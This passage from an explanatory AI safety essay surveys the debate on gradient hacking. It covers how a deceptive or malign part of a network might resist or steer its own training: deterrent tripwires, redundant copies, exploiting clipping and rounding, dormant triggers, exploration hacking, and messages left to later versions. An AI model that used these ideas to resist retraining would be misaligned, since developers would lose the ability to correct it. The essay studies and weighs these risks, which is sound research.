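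In the transformer, the rival strategy built a part that the in-context strategy needed, and then displaced the in-context strategy. This can't happen in a Bayesian mixture, where adding a rival hypothesis can only reduce the share of the others. In a network, honest learning could likewise build most of what a malign strategy requires, and the malign strategy could then gain influence much faster than its record of predictions would justify.

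Sharing also makes penalties less precise. If an honest and a malign strategy use the same second layer, correcting a false forecast by the malign one also changes weights that the honest one relies on. When a strategy loses its influence, the winning strategy may keep using much of its circuit. The network learned the in-context strategy quickly by reusing another strategy's second layer, which suggests that a defeated strategy might return after far less training than it first needed if the data came to favour it again. In a Bayesian learner, a defeated hypothesis would need enough new evidence to recover all the odds it had lost.

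Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a small mathematical model, in which two mechanisms share some components and compete over others. In this model, the slower mechanism displaces the faster one only if it eventually performs better. They tested this by making the matching character in the input identical to the one the network had to label, which removed the in-context strategy's disadvantage. The strategy then persisted to the end of training, and it showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer transformer. Apparently, when two strategies predict equally well, the one that forms first can remain dominant.

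## Gradient hacking: whether a subnetwork can keep influence it has not earned

Early leads, shared parts and weak penalties can accidentally leave a malign part of a network with more influence than its forecasts justify. A part might also affect its own updates in a way that preserves it, which would violate the third condition in the introduction.

A Bayesian hypothesis cannot alter the rule that reweights it, even if it manipulates events, but the way part of a network computes its output can change what training does to that part.

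### What the term covers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised the possibility in a footnote to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, while discussing mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. A mesa-optimizer that behaved well only to get through training would have a reason to stop training from changing its objective. They suggested it might make itself brittle, so that any change to the objective caused it to perform badly.

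Hubinger named the idea in *Gradient hacking* (2019) and described a scenario in which developers have a reliable tool for detecting deceptive reasoning, but it takes so many resources that they run it only once, after training. A deceptive model might steer its updates toward a successor that has the same harmful behaviour hard-coded and no longer does any reasoning for the tool to detect. Hubinger proposed inspecting the model throughout training, which requires tools that use fewer resources.

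Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has defined gradient hacking twice. In *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), it means that a model deliberately thinks in ways that guide gradient descent to make the changes the model wants. *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) gives a more exact definition with two conditions. The model must know something about how training could go that the training algorithm doesn't use, and it must use that knowledge to influence its own training over the medium term, even if the effect later disappears.

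Ngo later renamed this category "credit hacking" and kept "gradient hacking" for cases that exploit gradient descent itself. Ngo also doubted that the category was natural. A model might know that seizing a data centre would earn a high reward, but never do so because it has learned to obey people. That model would meet both conditions of the 2022 definition, although it is simply pursuing a goal it has learned.

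The budget argument fails if a part of the network keeps influence that its forecasts have not earned, whether or not that part contains any information about training, so the question it raises is broader than any of these definitions.

### A deterrent that training can remove

Hubinger's main example is a model that checks whether its objective has changed and fails badly if it has. On his account, the failure would never need to happen, because gradient descent would avoid any change that triggered it.

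Ngo doubts that this works. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a sudden failure further along doesn't affect the updates until training reaches it. Ngo expects training to cross the failure threshold, bounce back and cross again until something else changes. A gradual failure would affect the slope, but only because the model was already failing slightly, and the updates would then tend to remove whatever causes the failure.

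A small calculation shows how. Suppose that x measures some trait that helps the network predict, so the loss falls by 1 for each unit of x. A malign part adds a deterrent whose strength is another adjustable weight, c:

loss = −x + c × x²

(The loss can be negative here because only its slope matters.) If c stays at 2, x settles at 0.25 and the deterrent works. But the loss rises with c at the rate x², so gradient descent lowers c. With a step size of 0.1, c takes about 100 steps to fall from 2 to 1 and only about 25 more to reach zero, by which time x has risen to about 1. The fall speeds up because a weaker deterrent lets x grow, and a larger x steepens the gradient on c.

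Leo Gao describes the underlying confusion in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021). The loss is a fixed function of all the weights, and no setting of the weights can change that function. A malign part can instead shape a "partial loss landscape", the loss as a function of the other weights while its own stay fixed. The curve in x with c held at 2 is a partial landscape with a minimum at 0.25, but the full landscape has no minimum there because c also varies.

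The deterrent would last longer if the network needed c for something else. If lowering c by one unit also raised the loss by more than 0.0625 elsewhere, gradient descent would leave the deterrent alone or even strengthen it. Some researchers think gradient hacking is plausible only in cases like this, where removing the harmful ability would also damage abilities the network needs. Ngo similarly concedes that if the decision to resist comes from general reasoning, many slightly altered versions of the model might reach the same decision. But gradient descent can adjust many weights in a large network, and changing some of them may well separate the harmful ability from the needed ones.

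Hubinger replied that the most worrying model already has almost perfect loss. The loss then no longer pushes x upward, and only random drift and any biases built into training could still change the model. In the example, x would stay near zero, where the gradient on c also disappears, so the deterrent would remain while adding almost nothing to the loss. Ngo thought this was unlikely to matter because the real world is too complex for perfect scores and developers can keep setting harder tasks.

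### Why gradient descent is hard to exploit

Beren Millidge made a much more general case against gradient hacking in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), which the AI company Conjecture also published. The case is about models that learn from a fixed distribution of examples, and it starts from five properties of ideal gradient descent:

- It updates every weight at once, each according to its own effect on the loss.
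- It moves in the direction of steepest descent, not just in any direction that lowers the loss.
- It keeps no record of earlier gains or losses.
- It ignores how changes to several weights would interact.
- It measures the effect of infinitely small changes, whatever step it then takes.

When a malign part makes an honest part give a false output, gradient descent therefore changes the weights inside the malign part and the connections into and out of it. At the same time, it makes the honest part less sensitive to the interference and reduces the honest part's effect on the output. The malign part cannot shield any of these weights from change as long as a differentiable path connects them to the loss. One step on the small rain network likewise changed both the inside of unit B and the weight that followed it.

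The last two properties are meant to rule out threats. A threat works by making its target consider the consequences of an action, but gradient descent doesn't compute consequences beyond the local slope. Millidge expects gradient descent to set off any tripwire and then repair the damage in later steps.

The absence of a record rules out bargaining. A part gets no credit for having lowered the loss last week, or for being about to lower it next week, although any influence it gained earlier remains in the current weights. But past false forecasts leave no record either, so a malign part can regain what it loses, as Malign did in the ticket example. (Many optimisers used in practice also average recent gradients, which gives them a short memory.)

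Millidge's argument is convincing about the direction of the correction but much weaker about its speed. A correction with the right sign can still be tiny, as it was for predictors with a small share of the softmax mixture. Steepest descent also need not remove the malign part, and may instead train another part to cancel it.

### When a less Bayesian method is safer

Millidge argues that gradient descent leaves less room for a malign part than some methods that follow Bayes' rule more closely. This reverses the usual concern, raised by Hubinger, that SGD lacks the safeguards of Bayesian updating.

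Genetic algorithms make random changes to many copies of a model and keep the copies that do best. Metropolis-Hastings, a standard method of sampling from a Bayesian posterior, proposes a random change to one model. If each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the method always accepts a change that makes the model more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable. When the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the posterior probability, it accepts a change that raises the loss by 2 about 14 percent of the time.

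Suppose a random change improves ordinary forecasts, lowering the loss by 3, but also strengthens a malign part, raising the loss by 2. The change lowers the loss by 1 overall, so both methods can accept it. Gradient descent calculates the effect of each weight separately, so if different weights cause the two effects, it keeps the improvement and moves the harmful weights the other way. Millidge calls the room for such combined changes "slack" and predicts that gradient hackers would be easier to find in networks trained by genetic algorithms, though nobody in the exchange had tested this.

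Slack is a property of how a method searches. A full Bayesian mixture doesn't search. It keeps every hypothesis and scores each one separately, so slack doesn't affect its theorems. The comparison is with the sampler a developer might use to draw a single network from the posterior.

Millidge also infers that better optimisers make networks safer as well as more capable. A malign part might last through a whole training run in a region where the loss is extremely flat, and methods that take curvature into account would leave such regions sooner. A stronger optimiser therefore removes a malign part sooner if that part raises the training loss. If the malign solution fits the training data as well as the honest one, or slightly better, stronger optimisation gives no protection and may even favour it. In the earlier comparison, the malign solution had a slightly lower loss, so a perfect optimiser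 found it, while a sampler usually found the broader honest solution.

Biology has examples of parts that exploit a selection process. Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) mentions genes that bias which gene variants pass to the next generation. In the discussion below it, Ngo first doubted one of these examples, then found an explanation. Some male mice carry a gene on their Y chromosome that makes them father only sons, all of whom inherit it. The gene leaves twice as many copies as an unbiased version would, even as females become scarce and the population heads toward extinction.

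The analogy with training is loose. *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) points out that gradient descent estimates which direction is locally downhill and moves that way, while natural selection is only the result of some genotypes reproducing more than others. The essay describes recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, as the biggest difference between gradient descent and the process that makes sperm and eggs. Gradient descent has no random draw between variants that part of a network could bias in its own favor.

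### Reversing an update with counterevidence

Another argument against gradient hacking relies on the similarity between SGD and Bayes' rule rather than their difference. Bayesian updates are reversible. The false forecast on day eleven cut the odds of Malign against Accurate by a factor of 90, and later observations that favoured Malign by the same factor would restore them. The order of the evidence makes no difference, because the factors multiply. If SGD approximates Bayesian learning, then suitable data could remove any advantage a malign part has gained, and a part that cannot choose its own training data cannot keep that data out. The argument's proposer called it an intuition, some way short of a proof.

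The argument applies only if there is counterevidence, meaning examples on which the malign and honest forecasts differ. Suppose a malign rule gives a false forecast only when the instrument log contains a particular 20-digit number. A million days of logs without that number would not change the rule's odds. A developer who knew the number could train the false forecast away by adding a few examples that contain it and have the right answers, but a random guess would have only about one chance in 10^20 of finding it. The same commenter suggested that a model might acquire a hidden response like this during reinforcement learning, and that later training on fixed examples could not remove it in practice.

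Actual SGD is also less reversible than Bayes' rule. A unit whose output is zero on every training input receives no gradient, so changing the target answers alone cannot make it active again. Weight decay shrinks weights that current data don't support, even if earlier data did. Reversal can also be possible but very slow. For example, a softmax learner needed half a million steps to recover from odds of a million to one.

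### Gaps between theory and practice

Millidge lists four ways practical training departs from the ideal. The first is gradient clipping, which developers use to stop very large gradients from destabilising training. If clipping limited a weight's change to 0.001 per step, halving a weight of 100 would take at least 50,000 steps, no matter how bad the forecasts it caused.

The second is averaging over a batch. A part may help on some examples in a batch and do harm on others, so that the effects on its weights cancel. This loophole is limited, because effects that cancel by chance in one batch probably won't cancel in the next, since developers usually shuffle the data. If the effects cancel across all the data, the loss has no slope in that direction, and exact gradient descent wouldn't move the weights that way either.

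The other two are operations that gradients cannot pass through and the flat or badly curved regions already mentioned. Gao adds rounding, since computers store numbers with limited precision and can round a small enough gradient to zero. Ngo also lists rounding errors but calls exploiting them "pretty fiddly", and considers models that know the order of their training data or the step size.

A developer can detect most of these gaps without understanding what the network computes, by recording which gradients the clipping rule reduces, listing the operations that block gradients, and estimating the curvature of the loss. Millidge thinks only cancellation across batches would be hard to detect.

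### Two copies of the same part

Another proposal relies on redundancy. If two parts of the network independently cause the same harmful output, changing a weight in one of them doesn't change the output, because the other still causes it. The gradient on each weight would then be close to zero, so training would leave both parts in place.

In the discussion of *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021), Gao gave a short proof that a broad version of this fails. Let C(a, b) be the result when the two copies output a and b, and suppose C is differentiable where the copies agree. For the copies to be protected, C must have zero slope in both a and b whenever a = b. Define g(a) = C(a, a), the result when both copies output a. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of those two slopes, so it is zero everywhere and g is constant. Therefore, if the copies are always protected when they agree,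 the output they agree on has no effect on the result.

The critic was not satisfied, because the proposal had no dedicated component that combined the two outputs. Gao's proof also doesn't rule out protection that holds only at some settings, such as when the output has already failed so completely that a small change to either copy makes no difference. Below Ngo's 2021 essay, another participant asked what would make the two copies act together. If both respond to the same internal signal, gradient descent can change the weights that compute it, and having two copies doesn't protect that signal.

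It is also hard to see how the second copy would arise, because once one part does the job, an identical part adds nothing that training would reward. The critic suggested that both parts might have done useful general reasoning earlier in training. Another commenter expected the rest of the network to settle on whichever copy was slightly better.

### Attempts to build an example

Members of the research group EleutherAI tried to design a network by hand in which a malign subnetwork would survive training, and Gao wrote up the results. The design had an honest subnetwork that learned the intended task, a malign subnetwork with a different objective, and a mechanism that spoiled the honest subnetwork's output whenever the malign one did badly at its objective. The group hoped that training would then improve the malign subnetwork, because that would stop the spoiling.

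It failed for the same reason that c went to zero in the earlier example. The malign objective and the spoiling mechanism are also made of weights, so gradient descent would make the objective easier until any output satisfied it, and would disable the mechanism. To prevent this, the group needed to block updates to those components while still letting gradients pass through them to the malign subnetwork. They found no reliable way to do both in an ordinary architecture. The simplest protection is to multiply a part's output by zero, which stops all gradients from reaching that part but also removes its effect on the network.

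EleutherAI reported that the discussion produced neither good examples of gradient hackers nor a proof that none exist. Millidge also failed to construct toy gradient hackers, but acknowledged that this might reflect a lack of creativity. These failures are weak evidence against gradient hacking, because they are better evidence of how hard it is for people to design a gradient hacker by hand than of what a long training run or a far more capable model could produce. One critic of the EleutherAI project added that real gradient hacking would require a model that can model SGD, which a hand-built toy would not be able to do.

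One toy calculation in the online debate assumes that the malign part has the protection EleutherAI could not build. An honest part has a loss of zero. The malign part has a loss of 0.10 when it has all the influence and 1.45 when it has only a tenth. If the network's loss is the average of the two parts' losses, weighted by their shares of influence, it is 0.10 in the first case and 0.145 in the second. Gradient descent on the shares then gives the malign part more influence, even though the honest part alone would have zero loss. Bayes' rule would reduce the malign hypothesis's influence, because it scores each hypothesis on its own forecast. A loss of 1.45 against zero (in natural logarithms) would cut that hypothesis's odds by a factor of about four.

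This calculation shows what a gradient hacker would have to achieve, but each of its assumptions is doubtful. The malign part has to detect its own share, but that share is not among its inputs and would not ordinarily affect its output on a given example. Gradient descent must also leave the part itself unchanged. Finally, the calculation assumes that the loss of an averaged forecast is the average of the separate losses, which is not generally true, as its author conceded for one simple prediction task.

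### Patterns that reinforce themselves

A search can also get trapped even if nothing in it plans. Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a high-dimensional hill. The ball responds only to the ground beneath it. Small ridges deflect it, and it tends to end up following the ones that deflect it most effectively. Wentworth calls a pattern a demon if this kind of feedback lets it exploit the search more and more thoroughly.

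*Tessellating Hills* (2020) tests the idea on an invented loss function with 17 coordinates. The loss falls steadily along the first coordinate. Patterns of small hills, made of random sine waves, are added to this slope. Each pattern gets stronger as the search moves in that pattern's own direction, so a pattern that happens to push the search that way strengthens itself. The search uses ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size and a little random noise.

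For about 2,500 steps, the search progressed steadily along the first coordinate while the others wandered. Then a self-reinforcing combination of patterns formed and grew rapidly. By step 4,000, the search was stuck in a local minimum, although there were points with lower loss further along the first coordinate.

The author calls the model contrived and says it doesn't show how common such patterns are. The feedback that makes them possible is built into the loss function, and the published charts show a single run. One commenter reproduced the effect with only one pattern direction. Another suspected that the search was getting stuck on the first ridge it met, with no competition between patterns. A third tried 1,000 dimensions and saw the search apparently approach a minimum after 10,000 steps, but was unsure whether the settings suited the larger problem.

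The model has no data, forecasts or predictors, so it cannot show that a malign predictor would survive. But it shows that gradient descent on a fixed loss can strengthen a pattern that stops it from reaching a lower loss. A Bayesian mixture could not get stuck like this, because it never has to move from one hypothesis to another.

### What becomes of the budget

Gao divides possible gradient hackers into those that sit at a local minimum of the loss, those that exploit a flaw to avoid reaching a minimum, and those that change the loss by influencing the data. For the influence budget, it helps to divide the cases instead by whether the malign part makes false forecasts on the training data and whether the model influences that data.

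Millidge's argument is strongest when the data are fixed and the malign part is active, so that its false forecasts raise the training loss. Gradient descent then keeps reducing the part's influence or rewriting the part for as long as there is a slope to follow. But no fixed number of bits limits the part's false forecasts. How many it can make depends on the step size, the shape of the loss and the part's current share of influence. Developers also often stop training large models while the loss is still falling.

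A local minimum would remove the limit. Gao imagines a network stuck at one that performs perfectly 99 percent of the time and does something extremely dangerous the other 1 percent. Its average loss is 0.1, where a perfect network would have zero. Over 1,000 examples, Bayes' rule would shift the odds toward the perfect network by a factor of e^100, but gradient descent would not change the stuck network at all. Gao thinks such local minima are unlikely to matter in practice, because they become rarer as the number of weights grows, but admits to having no rigorous argument.

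A malign part that stays dormant on fixed training data can keep its influence without gradient hacking. Gao's example is a digit classifier that answers every training image correctly but would carry out a catastrophic plan if its input contained the factors of RSA-2048, the same signal as in Hubinger's exchange with Kosoy. Its loss is the same as a harmless classifier's, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two unchanged and gradient descent has no slope to follow. The malign part keeps whatever influence it had, subject only to the prior, random drift and penalties such as weight decay. Gao doubts that weight decay would help much, because it is a poor measure of complexity and batch normalization undermines it by rescaling the signals.

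Gao finds it far-fetched that training would build such a part, since doing so would not reduce the loss. That is reassuring about a separate circuit that does nothing else, but less so about Hubinger's deceptive model. There, the harmful behaviour would come from the same planning that produces the good forecasts, and training would maintain that planning. If developers keep training after the first false forecast, the part becomes active and the previous case applies, but if they have frozen the weights, the false forecast does not weaken it.

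The budget is weakest when the model influences its own data, as it does in reinforcement learning. Training can reward only the actions that the model tries. If the model takes some highly rewarded action once in a million attempts, there is only about a 10 percent chance that 100,000 attempts will include it. Ngo calls deliberately avoiding such actions exploration hacking. The malign part can then keep its influence even if the update rule works perfectly, because training never produces the evidence against it. Ngo also suggests that a model able to leave itself messages between episodes could make later versions more likely to resist training. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can resist training, but the question remains open.

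Bayesian learners have a version of this problem too, but their theorems still hold if the true hypothesis predicts the effects of the manipulation. There is no such theorem for networks. Weaker influence may be tolerable. Gao considers language models whose output ends up in the web text that trains their successors, and compares this to taking one step of reinforcement learning a year. But when developers train a language model on fixed text and then by reinforcement learning, its output directly affects its training data in the second stage, so a proof that gradient hacking is impossible on fixed text would not cover that stage.
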